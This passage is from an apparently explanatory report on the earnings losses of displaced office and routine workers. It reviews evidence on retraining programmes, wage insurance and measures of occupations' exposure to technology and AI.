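The estimate of $\beta$ is −0.0345 (standard error 0.0122), so workers from an occupation whose software requirements had grown one standard deviation faster lost about 3.4 percent more of their pay. The figure was almost the same for men and women, for people under and over 45, and for those with more and less schooling.

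The logarithm of zero is undefined, so these estimates cover only people who had found another job. They leave out any earnings lost because a worker was still unemployed.

### How a billing clerk loses pay

Braxton and Taska argue that employers start asking new hires for skills that some of their existing staff lack. Those staff can keep working as before while their jobs last, but if they are laid off, they no longer qualify for new jobs in their occupation and have to take lower-paid work in another.

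Suppose a billing clerk earns $40,000. Other employers install new software and pay $44,000 to clerks who can use it, but the clerk's employer keeps its old system, so the clerk's pay stays the same until the office closes. A clerk who knows the new software can then get a 10 percent raise by moving to another firm. One who does not might become a receptionist on $32,000, a 20 percent cut.

In Braxton and Taska's model, average pay among the displaced workers falls if

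$$\pi > \frac{\gamma}{\eta + \gamma}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of displaced workers who lack the new skills, $\gamma$ is the proportional raise for those who have them, and $\eta$ is the proportional cut for those who do not. With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.10/0.30, or one-third. If half of the displaced clerks lack the skills, average pay falls to $38,000, although no clerk earns that amount. If a quarter lack them, average pay rises to $41,000.

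Several results fit this explanation. Braxton and Taska report in their plain-language summary that the larger losses came from workers who changed occupation. Workers unemployed for seven weeks or less had about the same extra loss as those unemployed for longer, which suggests that their skills were already out of date when they lost their jobs. Growing demand for social or manual skills had no similar effect.

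Among people who changed occupation, nearly 80 percent of those from the most affected occupations moved to one that required fewer computer skills, compared with 30 percent of those from the least affected occupations. Part of this difference may arise because software requirements grew fastest in occupations such as engineering and finance. These occupations probably already used computers heavily, so most of the others open to these workers would have used computers less.

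The occupations where software requirements grew fastest were not shrinking, and their average pay rose faster than in other occupations. An occupation can therefore have steady employment and rising wages while the people laid off from it lose a lot. This is another reason not to assume that wage growth among accounting clerks meant every clerk benefited.

Braxton and Taska suggest that retraining during unemployment may help. In the example, learning the software would be worth $12,000 a year to a clerk who would otherwise become a receptionist.

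### Routine workers in European layoffs

European researchers have asked more directly whether routine workers lose more. In *Occupational Routine-Intensity and the Costs of Job Loss*, Blien, Dauth and Roth (2019) followed 312,634 German workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2010. The workers were aged 25 to 50 and had worked full-time for the three years before the layoff. Their workplaces had at least 50 employees and shrank by 30 percent or more within a year.

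The researchers ranked occupations by how much routine work they involved. Workers from the most routine quarter lost considerably more than those from the least routine quarter, and the gap lasted all six years of follow-up. In the main analysis, which used smaller differences in routine work among otherwise similar people, losses also grew with the amount of routine work.

Most of the extra loss came from working fewer days, at least at first. The effect on wages was smaller. Routine workers who found a job were more likely to have changed occupation, and their pay tended to be near the bottom of the range for the new one. An occupation score, like the one used for telephone operators, would miss that part of the loss.

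Yakymovych (2022), in *Consequences of job loss for routine workers*, made a similar comparison using Swedish records and also found larger losses for routine workers. Moving to a non-routine occupation did not reduce their losses, and those who switched seem to have done worse in the first few years. Cortes, by contrast, found that wages grew faster for American men who left routine work. The results probably differ because many of those men left for a better offer, while the Swedish workers had lost their jobs and had to take what they could find.

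Goos, Rademakers and Röttger studied workers from a single plant that closed. Ivanov (2024), in *This Job Ain’t What It Used to Be*, lists their study among those that found larger losses for people from more routine jobs.

These results do not show that clerks lose as much as factory workers. In the German study, only 39 percent of the displaced workers had service occupations, which include office jobs, and 28 percent were women. Maczulskij, an economist at the Finnish research institute ETLA, studied plant closures and found that workers in routine cognitive jobs, which include much clerical work, moved into abstract work more easily and lost less pay than workers in routine manual jobs. Clerks may still lose more than managers or professionals, but the Finnish comparison suggests that averages for all routine workers overstate what clerks lose.

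### Job loss after the work has changed

A job can also change a great deal while keeping the same title. Ivanov tested whether this makes a layoff more costly, using a German government survey in which workers chose their main activity from a list. After harmonisation, the list has 11 tasks, such as "typewriting/calculating" and "scheduling/coordinating". Ivanov calculated the share of workers in each occupation who chose each task, then measured how far the mix had moved:

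$$D(o,t,t') = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{11} q_{jot}\,q_{jot'}}{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{11} q_{jot}^2 \times \sum_{j=1}^{11} q_{jot'}^2}}$$

Here $q_{jot}$ is the share of workers in occupation $o$ whose main task in year $t$ is $j$, and $t'$ is a later year. The distance $D$ is 0 if the mix of main tasks stays the same and 1 if the old and new tasks do not overlap.

Even the "high" level of change in this study was fairly modest. The quarter of displaced workers whose occupations had changed most since the workers entered them had an average distance of about 0.013. An office occupation would change by about that much if the share of its workers who mainly type fell from 80 to 70 percent and the share who mainly schedule rose from 20 to 30 percent. The measure leaves out changes in workers' secondary tasks, so the jobs may have changed more than it shows.

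The study covers 14,527 people who lost their jobs in plant closures between 1979 and 2010. The table ranks them by how much their occupations had changed and compares the bottom quarter, whose occupations had hardly changed, with the middle half and the top quarter. Amounts are in 1995 euros, averaged over the years after the closure.

| Outcome after the closure | Hardly any change | Some change | Most change |
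|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly earnings | €4,784 | €8,207 | €11,689 |
| Extra fall compared with the first group | – | €3,423 | €6,906 |
| Extra fall after adjustment | – | €2,083 | €4,441 |
| Extra fall after adjustment, people with jobs only | – | €657 | €1,859 |
| Extra fall in the chance of having a job, after adjustment | – | 3 points | 7 points |
| Extra days without work per year, after adjustment | – | 13 | 27 |

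The adjustment was necessary because the groups were at different stages of their careers. Workers whose occupations had changed most were older on average and had spent nearly 14 years in those occupations, compared with seven for the first group, so their pay would have grown more slowly even without a closure. Ivanov therefore measured the same gap among workers who had kept their jobs and subtracted it from the gap among displaced workers.

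After this adjustment, the workers whose occupations had changed most still lost about 90 percent more than those whose occupations had hardly changed. More than half of the extra loss came from being out of work. Among people who found a job, the extra loss was about €840 a year for those who returned to their old occupation and about €1,750 for those who changed occupation, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

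Ivanov interprets the results as evidence that skills are tied to a particular generation of technology, called the worker's skill vintage. Someone who learned bookkeeping on paper ledgers and never moved to software has an old skill vintage, which may matter little until they have to apply for a new job.

The extra loss was about €4,900 a year for people aged 41 or over but less than €2,000 for younger people. Braxton and Taska found no such difference by age. This may be because they counted only people who had found another job, whereas much of the extra loss among older Germans came from not working.

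Ivanov's paper is a preliminary draft, and one of its checks weakens the result. People who have spent longer in an occupation have usually seen it change more, so Ivanov repeated the analysis using only changes in the last ten years. Earnings losses still grew with task change, but by less, and the effect on employment almost disappeared. The evidence also comes largely from factory workers. About 65 percent of the most affected group had manufacturing occupations, compared with 11 percent of the least affected.

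### Did the workers differ to begin with?

In all of these comparisons, people in routine or shrinking occupations may lose more for reasons other than what happened to their occupation. For example, they may have fewer qualifications, which would make it harder for them to find work after any layoff.

After Ivanov's adjustment, the gap between the most and least affected groups fell from about €6,900 to €4,400, which suggests that a little over a third of it came from differences that also appeared among people who kept their jobs. The rest could reflect differences that matter only when someone has to look for work, such as interview skills.

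In the German study of mass layoffs, earnings before the layoff followed almost the same path in the most and least routine occupations. This makes it less likely that the routine workers were already falling behind. Blien and colleagues also note that larger German firms cutting only part of their workforce must draw up a plan that selects whom to lay off mainly by length of service. Managers therefore had little freedom to lay off their weakest routine workers first.

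A stronger test compares workers displaced from the same kind of job in different regions. *Regional structural change and the effects of job loss* reports that Germans displaced from routine manual jobs had substantially larger and longer-lasting losses in regions where such jobs were declining most. The region should matter much less if the workers' own weaknesses explained all of their losses. But regions losing factory jobs may also be short of other work, and the result does not cover clerks.

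Comparing people who changed occupation with those who did not gives weaker evidence, because workers partly choose whether to switch. The economist Bana therefore compared displaced workers by how fast their old occupation was growing, which does not depend on what they did after losing their jobs. Workers from occupations with falling demand still had worse outcomes. Employment offices could also use the growth rate, since they can look it up on the day someone is laid off.

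The harm from occupational decline can also depend on how specialised a worker is. Ek (2025), in *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, used Swedish records to estimate how much each worker would give up by moving to their best alternative occupation. Generalists, who would give up little, were more likely to leave routine work, and their wages then grew about as fast as those of similar people who had started in non-routine jobs. Specialists mostly stayed, and their wages grew more slowly than those of specialists in non-routine work.

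The objection probably explains a substantial part of the raw gap in losses, but not most of it. The evidence is much better for factory workers than for office staff.

### The Goldman Sachs analysis

In April 2026, Goldman Sachs economists published a note on American workers displaced by technology. They used surveys that had followed more than 20,000 people, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, Fortune).

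Economists identified the occupations that lost the most jobs to technology in each decade since 1980. Over the ten years after losing a job, the real earnings of workers displaced from these occupations grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

For example, if the pay of never-displaced workers rose by 20 percent over the decade, pay would rise by about 10 percent for workers displaced from technology-hit occupations and 15 percent for other displaced workers. Those from technology-hit occupations would end the decade earning about 8 percent less than never-displaced workers and 4 percent less than other displaced workers.

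The 5-point gap is the better measure of technology's added effect, because both groups had lost a job. The 10-point gap probably overstates the effect of displacement, because its comparison group is workers who were never displaced, which Krolikowski warns against.

Displaced workers from technology-hit occupations took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, according to a note reported by KTVZ, a television station in Oregon. Their pay in the new job was more than 3 percent lower than before, while other displaced workers' pay barely changed. The note attributes most of the damage to occupational downgrading, in which displaced workers moved into more routine jobs that needed fewer analytical and social skills. Recessions added roughly three weeks to the difference in time spent unemployed.

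Younger, college-educated and urban workers had cumulative losses about half those of other technology-displaced workers. They changed occupation more readily and often moved into more analytical work. But people displaced between 25 and 35 built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later, and were less likely to be married at any given age than people who were never displaced.

Workers who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their job had about 2 points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. The courses may not have caused these differences, since people who enrol may be more motivated or better able to afford time without pay.

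The note is an investment bank's research for its clients, and it infers the cause of a job loss from the person's occupation. If typing jobs are declining nationally, a typist whose employer goes bankrupt for unrelated reasons counts as displaced by technology. A worker whose job was automated counts as an ordinary displaced worker if their occupation was growing. Both errors make the two groups look more alike, so the true effect of losing a job to a machine could be larger than 5 points. It could also be smaller if people in the declining occupations already had weaker prospects.

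### Office staff in the latest American survey

Between 2023 and 2025, about 316,000 office and administrative support workers, including clerks, secretaries and tellers, lost a job they had held for at least three years, according to the newest displacement survey from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The table shows their situation in January 2026. The 2024 figures, for people displaced between 2021 and 2023, come from the bureau's *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job and employment status* (2024).

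| Situation at the time of the survey | All displaced workers, 2026 | Office staff, 2026 | Office staff, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 66.1% | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| Unemployed and looking for work | 18.3% | 29.5% | 17.0% |
| Neither working nor looking | 15.7% | 6.7% | 14.6% |

Displaced office staff were about as likely as other displaced workers to have a job, but those without one were far more likely to still be looking for work. The share of displaced office staff who were unemployed had also risen sharply since the previous survey.

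The increase may be partly due to chance. The survey covers about 60,000 households, so the figures for office staff probably come from fewer than 150 people. Timing could also matter, because the figures combine everyone who lost a job from January 2023 to December 2025, and a group with many recent layoffs will have more people still looking for work.

The bureau does not publish pay changes by occupation. Across all occupations, about 49 percent of people who had moved from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. More than a quarter had taken a pay cut of 20 percent or more. These figures leave out people who could find only part-time work, who made up about one in ten of those who had lost full-time jobs and were working again.

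The closest available figures for bank and insurance staff cover the finance and insurance industry, which includes well-paid analysts and managers as well as clerks. About 58 percent of the industry's displaced workers had found another job, and 27 percent were unemployed.

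## Retraining programmes: randomised trials and matched comparisons

Nearly three in ten of the displaced office workers in the January 2026 survey were unemployed and looking for work. Governments usually offer such workers retraining. The United States first trained workers on a large scale under a 1962 law passed partly in response to automation (Jacobs 2025, *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*). About 1.9 million people took part between 1963 and 1972. The programme typically trained men as machinists, mechanics and welders, and women for the kind of clerical and administrative jobs that computers took over in the following decades.

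### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Comparing what people earned just before a course with what they earned after it usually overstates the course's benefit, because people tend to sign up when their pay is unusually low. A clerk who has just been laid off would probably be earning more a year later with or without a course. Economists call the fall in pay before training the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter.

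Students lose earnings even when a course is free, because they work less and have less time to look for a job while attending it. This loss is called the lock-in effect.

An invented example shows both problems. Two clerks lose the same kind of job, and one of them takes a six-month course.

| Earnings per quarter | Clerk who retrains | Clerk who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A year before the course | $10,000 | $10,000 |
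| Just before the course | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| First quarter of the course | $0 | $6,000 |
| Second quarter of the course | $0 | $8,000 |
| Every quarter after that | $9,500 | $8,500 |

The first clerk's quarterly pay rises by $5,500 between the start and end of the course. The second clerk's rises by $4,500 without a course, so the course adds only $1,000 a quarter. At that rate, the first clerk needs three and a half years to earn back the $14,000 given up while studying.

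A study that stops two years after the course will therefore show that the clerk lost money by taking it, while one that ignores the months in the classroom will show a gain. Although this course works, the clerk still ends up earning less than in the old job.

Comparing trainees with other displaced workers, as Goldman Sachs did, reduces the bias from the dip in earnings before enrolment, but not the bias from other differences between people who enrol and people who don't. A randomised trial addresses both kinds of bias.

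### A trial in American job centres

*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports the largest test of ordinary American retraining covered here. Mathematica, a research firm, ran the trial for the US Department of Labor to test services funded by the Workforce Investment Act of 1998. Congress replaced that law in 2014 with the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which kept much the same services for much the same people.

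The job centres offered three levels of help. Anyone could use basic services, such as a room with computers and job listings. Some people also got help from staff, including one-to-one counselling and skills assessments. The most expensive level was training, which the centres paid for with vouchers.

Between November 2011 and April 2013, Mathematica randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to three groups. The first could receive all three levels of help, the second could receive everything except training paid for by the programme, and the third could receive only the basic services. These limits lasted 15 months. The 28 areas were chosen at random, so the results should represent the whole country.

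The table gives the differences between groups in 2012 dollars. An asterisk marks those that are not statistically significant. The survey covers 30 months, and the government's employment records cover 36.

| Effect of offering | Enrolled in any training | Total earnings, survey | Total earnings, records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, on top of staff help | +9 points | −$3,684* | −$1,451* |
| Staff help, on top of basic services | +7 points* | +$7,100 | +$3,300 |

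The offer of training did not raise earnings. The lock-in effect appears in the survey, where the group offered training earned about $650 a quarter less in the first year. In the official records, the group was earning $149 a quarter more by the third year. At that rate it would have needed about ten more quarters to make up its earlier losses, but neither the $650 nor the $149 is clearly different from zero.

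This is weaker evidence against training than it seems, because the two groups trained at similar rates. Half of those offered training enrolled in some, but so did 41 percent of those refused it, who paid for it themselves or found other funding. If training raised each trainee's pay by $1,000 a quarter, the 9-point gap in enrolment would make average pay in the two groups differ by only $90 a quarter, which the trial could not have detected. Mathematica itself calls the evidence on training inconclusive.

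The result for staff help is more convincing and rather surprising. People offered it received, on average, only 27 more minutes of one-to-one assistance than people who were not, yet they earned 7 percent more according to the records and 20 percent more according to the survey. The records are probably the better guide to the size of the gain, since they cover everyone in the trial and do not depend on memory, though they miss self-employment and some other jobs. Mathematica suggests that counsellors may have helped people choose better courses or finish them. People offered staff help were more likely to earn a credential, even though the programme wasn't paying for their training.

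### Who took part in the trial

About 42 percent of the participants were in the Dislocated Worker programme, which mainly serves laid-off workers who are unlikely to return to their old occupation or industry. The others were in the Adult programme, which gives priority to people on low incomes. Mathematica does not list participants' former occupations, so the number of displaced office workers is unknown.

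| At the start of the trial | Adult programme | Dislocated Worker programme |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 61% | 60% |
| Employed at some time in the past five years | 67% | 91% |
| Average hourly wage in last job | $12.56 | $15.65 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 11% | 18% |
| Aged 43 or over | 29% | 52% |

The dislocated workers in the second column could well include many former clerks. Results for this group were no clearer than those for everyone. According to the records, dislocated workers offered training earned $5,900 a quarter and those not offered it earned $5,374, but the difference is not statistically significant. In the survey, the group offered training earned slightly less near the end.

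The trial also coincided with high unemployment, about 8 percent nationally in 2012, and with the lowest funding for the two programmes in more than a decade. Some areas ran out of money for training. About one in five trainees left a course before finishing it, and only 41 percent of those who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it.

### Training for one industry

Randomised trials of sectoral training, which prepares people for jobs in one industry, have found much larger gains. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed these trials and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent after the training, and that the gains lasted.

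Unlike an ordinary voucher, these programmes screen applicants before accepting them, teach general workplace skills as well as an occupation, and help with problems outside the classroom. Katz and colleagues found that one of them, WorkAdvance, raised earnings by getting people into higher-paying industries and occupations.

WorkAdvance enrolled 2,564 people between June 2011 and June 2013 (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019, *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation*). Four organisations in Tulsa, New York City and north-east Ohio ran it. Some of its effects were still growing after three years. WorkAdvance recruited at almost exactly the same time as the job-centre trial, so the weak economy can't fully explain why the job-centre training had so little effect.

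Sectoral programmes provide the best evidence that retraining can work, but they are for low-wage workers. A 20 percent gain takes someone on $25,000 a year to $30,000. A displaced clerk who earned $40,000 would take a 25 percent pay cut by accepting the same $30,000 job. To help that clerk, a programme would have to lead to better-paid jobs, which usually require longer training. The results also apply only to people who would pass the programmes' screening.

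Jacobs also objects that training may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them. If a hospital has one opening and hires a trainee, the trial records the trainee's gain but usually misses the loss to whoever would otherwise have been hired. This matters less for a small programme in a large city than it would if a whole occupation were retraining at once.

### Workers who lost jobs to imports

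Trade Adjustment Assistance is an American programme for people who lose jobs because of imports. Their situation is closer to that of workers displaced by a machine, because their old industry may not be hiring.

The programme's record looks poor in a national evaluation that Jacobs describes. Researchers matched participants with similar displaced workers outside the programme. In the first couple of years, participants were much less likely to have a job, probably because many were in training. Four years after losing their jobs, they still worked less than the comparison group and earned slightly less.

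Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, note that the benefits of this programme's retraining can take years to appear, so four years may not be long enough to see them. The clerk in the example above would still have been behind after three years, even though the course worked.

The comparison may also make the programme look worse than it was. If imports had damaged the participants' whole industry, while the comparison workers had lost their jobs for reasons specific to one firm, the comparison workers could more easily return to their previous kind of work. Studies of laid-off workers in declining occupations suggest that this difference alone can have a large effect.

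### Trainees from AI-exposed jobs

Former office workers feature much more clearly in recent research on AI exposure. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied people who trained through American job centres between 2012 and 2023. Among those from the most exposed occupations, the most common former jobs included customer service representative, cashier and office clerk.

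The main measure of exposure dates from around 2017, before ChatGPT. Seven people rated how easily machine learning could do each task in an occupation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Hyman and colleagues called an occupation highly exposed if its average rating was above the median. The ratings are strongly related to how much routine office work an occupation involves, so for the earlier years the study is largely about ordinary computerisation. The average occupation scored 3.47 with a standard deviation of only 0.10, so many "high" and "low" occupations had nearly the same score.

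The researchers compared each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help from the same system. The two had to have left the programme in the same year and come from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of the exposure ranking. Among the people who met those conditions, the researchers looked for the closest match on age, sex, schooling, location and other characteristics. The estimate is then a weighted average of the differences within pairs:

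$$\hat{\tau}_q = \sum_i w_i\,\big(Y_{i,q} - Y_{m(i),q}\big)$$

- $Y_{i,q}$ is what trainee $i$ earned in quarter $q$, counted from the end of the programme.
- $Y_{m(i),q}$ is what the matched person $m(i)$ earned in the same quarter after leaving.
- $w_i$ is the weight on the pair, which is larger for closer matches. The weights add up to 1.
- $\hat{\tau}_q$ is the estimated return to training in that quarter.

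In the first version of the study, from August 2025, trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, in 2010 dollars. The difference was about 14 percent of the trainees' previous earnings. Their return was about 25 percent lower than the return for trainees from less exposed occupations.

### How far to trust the estimate

The researchers did not match people on earlier pay, yet the two groups earned similar amounts in the three quarters before the programme. This is good evidence that the Ashenfelter dip does not explain the result. Hyman and colleagues also argue that the matching is credible because caseworkers decide who gets training, which adds an element of chance.

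The argument about caseworkers is less persuasive. A good caseworker will approve the people most likely to benefit, and those who ask for training may already have a particular job in mind. Earlier pay would not necessarily reflect either of these differences. Jacobs and Canedy tried a similar matching method and concluded that it could not rule them out.

The lock-in effect is a bigger problem. Trainees stayed in the programme for one to two quarters longer than their matches, but the study counts earnings only from when each person left. Highly exposed workers had been earning about $44,000 a year, or $11,000 a quarter. If the extra time cost them one to two quarters' pay, they would need between 7 and 15 quarters to recover it with a gain of $1,470 a quarter. This probably overstates the cost, because some worked part-time while training and others would have been unemployed anyway. But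 the study follows people for only three quarters after they leave, so it cannot show whether the gains last long enough to make up the loss.

The sample also includes only 108,215 of more than 1.6 million periods of training, mainly because most records lack occupation codes. The main results cover only people with some earnings in all six quarters studied, which leaves out anyone who failed to find work afterward. Hyman and colleagues report that including people without earnings hardly changes the result.

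Karen Ni, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette in *AI took your job — can retraining help?* that people in the sample could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as a regional office closing. She also warned against applying the results to everyone, because the programme mostly serves people on lower incomes.

### The penalty for AI-intensive work

Trainees who aimed for an AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than the $1,470 average for people from highly exposed jobs. Hyman and colleagues concluded that exposed workers mostly adjust by avoiding AI rather than by learning to work with it.

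However, "AI-intensive" here means any occupation with above-median exposure, and office clerks and customer service representatives are among the most exposed. Someone who took a bookkeeping course to get another office job could count as aiming for AI-intensive work. The lower return may therefore partly reflect weak demand for clerical staff, and it is weak evidence of what a displaced clerk would gain from learning to use AI.

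People also chose their own target occupations, so those who aimed for exposed ones may have differed from the rest. The $1,470 average includes some of these people, so the 29 percent figure is a rough guide to the gap between the two choices.

The study estimates that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI-retrainable", meaning that people who leave them tend to move into more exposed work and earn more. It also ranks occupations with an index that multiplies the change in exposure by a rescaled change in earnings:

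$$M(x) = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Here $x$ is the effect on earnings, and $M$ runs from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. If the effects range from a 20 percent loss to a 30 percent gain, an occupation whose trainees lost 10 percent gets an $M$ of 0.2, so its index will be positive as long as its trainees moved into more exposed work. A positive index therefore doesn't mean that retraining raised earnings. The only broad groups with a positive index were legal, computing and mathematical, and arts and media occupations.

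### What changed in the revision

Hyman and colleagues have since revised the study, adding data for 2024. The new results are more favourable to retraining, especially in recent years.

| | First version | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–2023 | 2012–2024 |
| Return for people from highly exposed jobs | $1,470 a quarter on average | About $1,000 before 2020, rising to $3,000 in 2022–2024 |
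| Return for people from less exposed jobs | Higher, but mostly from recent years | High throughout |
| Main explanation | Employers short of staff value training more | Trainees moved to less exposed occupations |
| Occupations that are "AI-retrainable" | 25–40% | "A large share" |

Another revised version by Hyman and colleagues puts the returns at about $900 and $2,900, so the estimates are still changing slightly, but their direction is the same in both versions. At a gain of $3,000 a quarter, a trainee who had given up one to two quarters' pay would recover it in about one to two years.

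The revision also attributes part of the rise to the growth of courses that teach skills useful alongside AI, but gives more weight to moves into less exposed work. This conclusion is softer than the first version's advice to avoid AI.

A clerk should still be careful about expecting $3,000. Employers were unusually short of staff in 2022, and the first version found that training paid best under those conditions. If AI displaced many office workers at once, they would be retraining in a much weaker job market. But Hyman and colleagues cite a review of more than 200 evaluations which suggests that such programmes work better when jobs are scarce. It is therefore unclear how well these results would carry over to a large wave of layoffs.

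### Where retrained workers went

Jacobs and Canedy used the same government records to study whether the programmes moved people out of routine work. They examined about 23 million periods of participation, mostly between 2017 and 2023. Fewer than 5 percent included any formal training, because most people came only for help finding a job.

Among participants with usable records, 27 percent went back to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. The researchers scored each outcome with an index:

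$$I = 0.5\,W + 0.25\,C + 0.25\,M$$

$W$ measures the change in wages, $C$ the move away from routine mental work and $M$ the move away from routine manual work. A score of 0 means no change, and the best possible score is 1. The median was 0.01. Most of the good scores came from higher wages, not from a change in the type of work.

People who received training did somewhat better. About 76 percent of them had higher real earnings afterward, and 39 percent moved to jobs with less routine mental work, compared with 22 percent of those without training. The most common jobs before training were customer service representative (4.2 percent), cashier (3.5 percent) and labourer (2.6 percent). Afterward, 16.1 percent were truck drivers, 5.2 percent registered nurses, 4.8 percent practical nurses (whose training is shorter) and 3.2 percent customer service representatives.

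These figures compare earnings before and after training, so the Ashenfelter dip applies. The 2023 trainees had earned roughly $2,600 a quarter before they entered, about half as much as other participants, so nearly any steady job would have raised their pay. The people in Hyman and colleagues' sample had earned about four times as much as these trainees, which makes that sample unusual.

The index covers only about 1 in 100 participants, because it requires data on wages and occupations from both before and after the programme. It leaves out people who were still unemployed, so the true results are probably worse than the index shows.

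The choice of measure also matters for office workers. Jacobs and Canedy count a move to less routine work as a success, but AI can do some non-routine work too. A filing clerk who retrained to write reports would score well on their index but might be more exposed to AI than before.

The most useful finding for programme design is that apprenticeships, in which an employer trains people on the job, had the best results. Apprentices are a select group, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the trials of sectoral training, which also depends on knowing what employers want. Only about 2 percent of training under the current law is through apprenticeships.

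### Wage insurance

Retraining is meant to raise what a displaced worker can earn. Wage insurance instead covers part of the difference in pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If a billing clerk on $40,000 lost her job and became a receptionist on $32,000, a scheme that covered half the gap for two years would pay her $4,000 a year.

She has to be working to receive the money, so there is no lock-in effect. She also has a reason to accept a job quickly, before a long spell of unemployment makes employers wary. But the payments stop after two years, and unless her pay has grown by then, she is back to losing $8,000 a year. The scheme also doesn't help people who can't find work at all, and being out of work accounted for a large part of the loss among older telephone operators and displaced German workers.

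Trade Adjustment Assistance includes a form of wage insurance. According to Jacobs and Canedy, recent research suggests that this insurance raised employment in the short run and total earnings in the long run. Those results are better than the national evaluation found for the programme's retraining. But the workers studied had been hurt by imports, and office workers displaced by software might respond differently.

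Retraining suits younger workers better, because a clerk of 30 has decades to recover the cost of a nursing course, while a clerk of 60 may retire before breaking even. Wage insurance would suit older workers, and also people such as toll collectors, who could not easily have retrained for a job that paid their old wage.

### Current American policy

The United States spends little on retraining. According to Jacobs and Canedy, about 200,000 people a year receive training vouchers through the main programmes, which cost $500 million in total. That is $2,500 each, enough for a short course but not for a degree. The government spends $25 billion a year on Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families pay for college. People with a voucher can choose from more than 75,000 courses, but they have no comparable data on how well each one works.

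The Department of Labor has started to offer "Reskill" grants for displaced workers, citing economic changes caused by AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the grants do not require participants to have lost their jobs to AI or to train for work that uses it. This is sensible, because few laid-off workers could prove that AI was the cause, but it means the grants' results won't show how well retraining works for people displaced by AI.

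Third Way, a Washington think tank, has recently called for more apprenticeships, better unemployment insurance and federal wage insurance for people whom AI pushes into lower-paid jobs, according to The Hill. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) predicts that AI's effects will be uneven, so it favours targeted measures that can adapt as those effects become clearer. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the size of the problem does not justify delay. These positions are compatible, since spending on wage insurance adjusts automatically to the number of people displaced.

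### Where the trials and comparisons clash

In both the trials and the matched comparisons, people lose earnings while they train, and ordinary courses have often failed to make up the loss within two or three years. Estimates of how much training adds to earnings afterwards differ.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The job-centre trial found that offering people training had no significant effect on their earnings. Mathematica estimates, under some assumptions, that taking the training could have about three times the effect of being offered it. Even if the $149 difference in the third year was not due to chance, the effect of taking the training would be only about $450 a quarter, whereas the matched comparison by Hyman and colleagues found about $1,000 for people from highly exposed jobs before 2020. But the trial's estimate is so imprecise that the two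 results may not conflict.

The results of the matched comparisons also conflict. Mathematica describes two earlier ones, both of which found that training eventually raised the earnings of people in the Adult programme. Neither found any benefit for dislocated workers, even two or more years after enrolment. Yet about a third of the trainees in the records that Hyman and colleagues used were in the Dislocated Worker programme, and their average return was large.

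Timing may explain this, since the earlier studies cover a different period and the newer returns rose sharply after 2020. Or the gains may have come mostly from the low-income trainees. In that case displaced clerks would benefit less, because they have more pay to recover and less to gain from an entry-level job. None of the trials reports results for displaced office workers separately, and Jacobs has called for new trials that focus on people who lose their jobs to technology.

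## Highly educated workers whose skills lost value

Few of the workers described so far had a university degree, partly because of what machines could do. In *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) compared patents with job descriptions as far back as the 1850s. Until the 1980s, manual occupations were the most exposed to important inventions. Since then, routine office work has become increasingly exposed, while work that depends on dealing with people has been little exposed throughout.

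Some graduates have still lost earnings to new technology, though less visibly than the telephone operators did. Their occupation may keep growing while people trained in an older method earn less. Their losses then depend on when they learned their skills (their "skill vintage"), as in Ivanov's study of plant closures.

### Matching inventions to tasks

The broadest evidence comes from a later paper by the same economists. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, separated technology that does people's tasks for them from technology that helps people do their tasks. The figures below come from the November 2025 revision. The method has four steps:

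1. GPT-4, an AI language model, sorted the tasks in a dictionary of occupations into routine and non-routine ones. About 62 percent were routine.
2. The researchers picked out "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. These are the top tenth by a score that combines the two qualities.
3. They measured how closely the wording of each patent matched the routine and non-routine tasks of each occupation.
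4. They linked the results to individual workers' earnings in US tax records.

The paper classifies a patent as labour-saving for an occupation if it resembles the occupation's routine tasks, and as complementary if it resembles the non-routine ones. For example, a patent for processing medical savings accounts was closest to the routine work of insurance claims clerks, while one for estimating construction costs was closest to the non-routine work of architects. The same invention can be both, as with a method of copying DNA that counts as complementary for biochemists but labour-saving for laboratory technicians.

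A worker's exposure is:

$$\xi^{j}_{kot} = \theta^{j}_{o}\,\log\Big(1 + \sum_{b \in B_{kt}} \tilde{\rho}^{\,j}_{ob}\Big)$$

- $j$ is the type of task, routine or non-routine.
- $\theta^j_o$ is the share of occupation $o$'s tasks that are of that type.
- $B_{kt}$ is the set of breakthrough patents that firms in industry $k$ received in year $t$.
- $\tilde{\rho}^{\,j}_{ob}$ is the similarity between patent $b$ and those tasks, from 0 to 1. The researchers set weak matches to 0.

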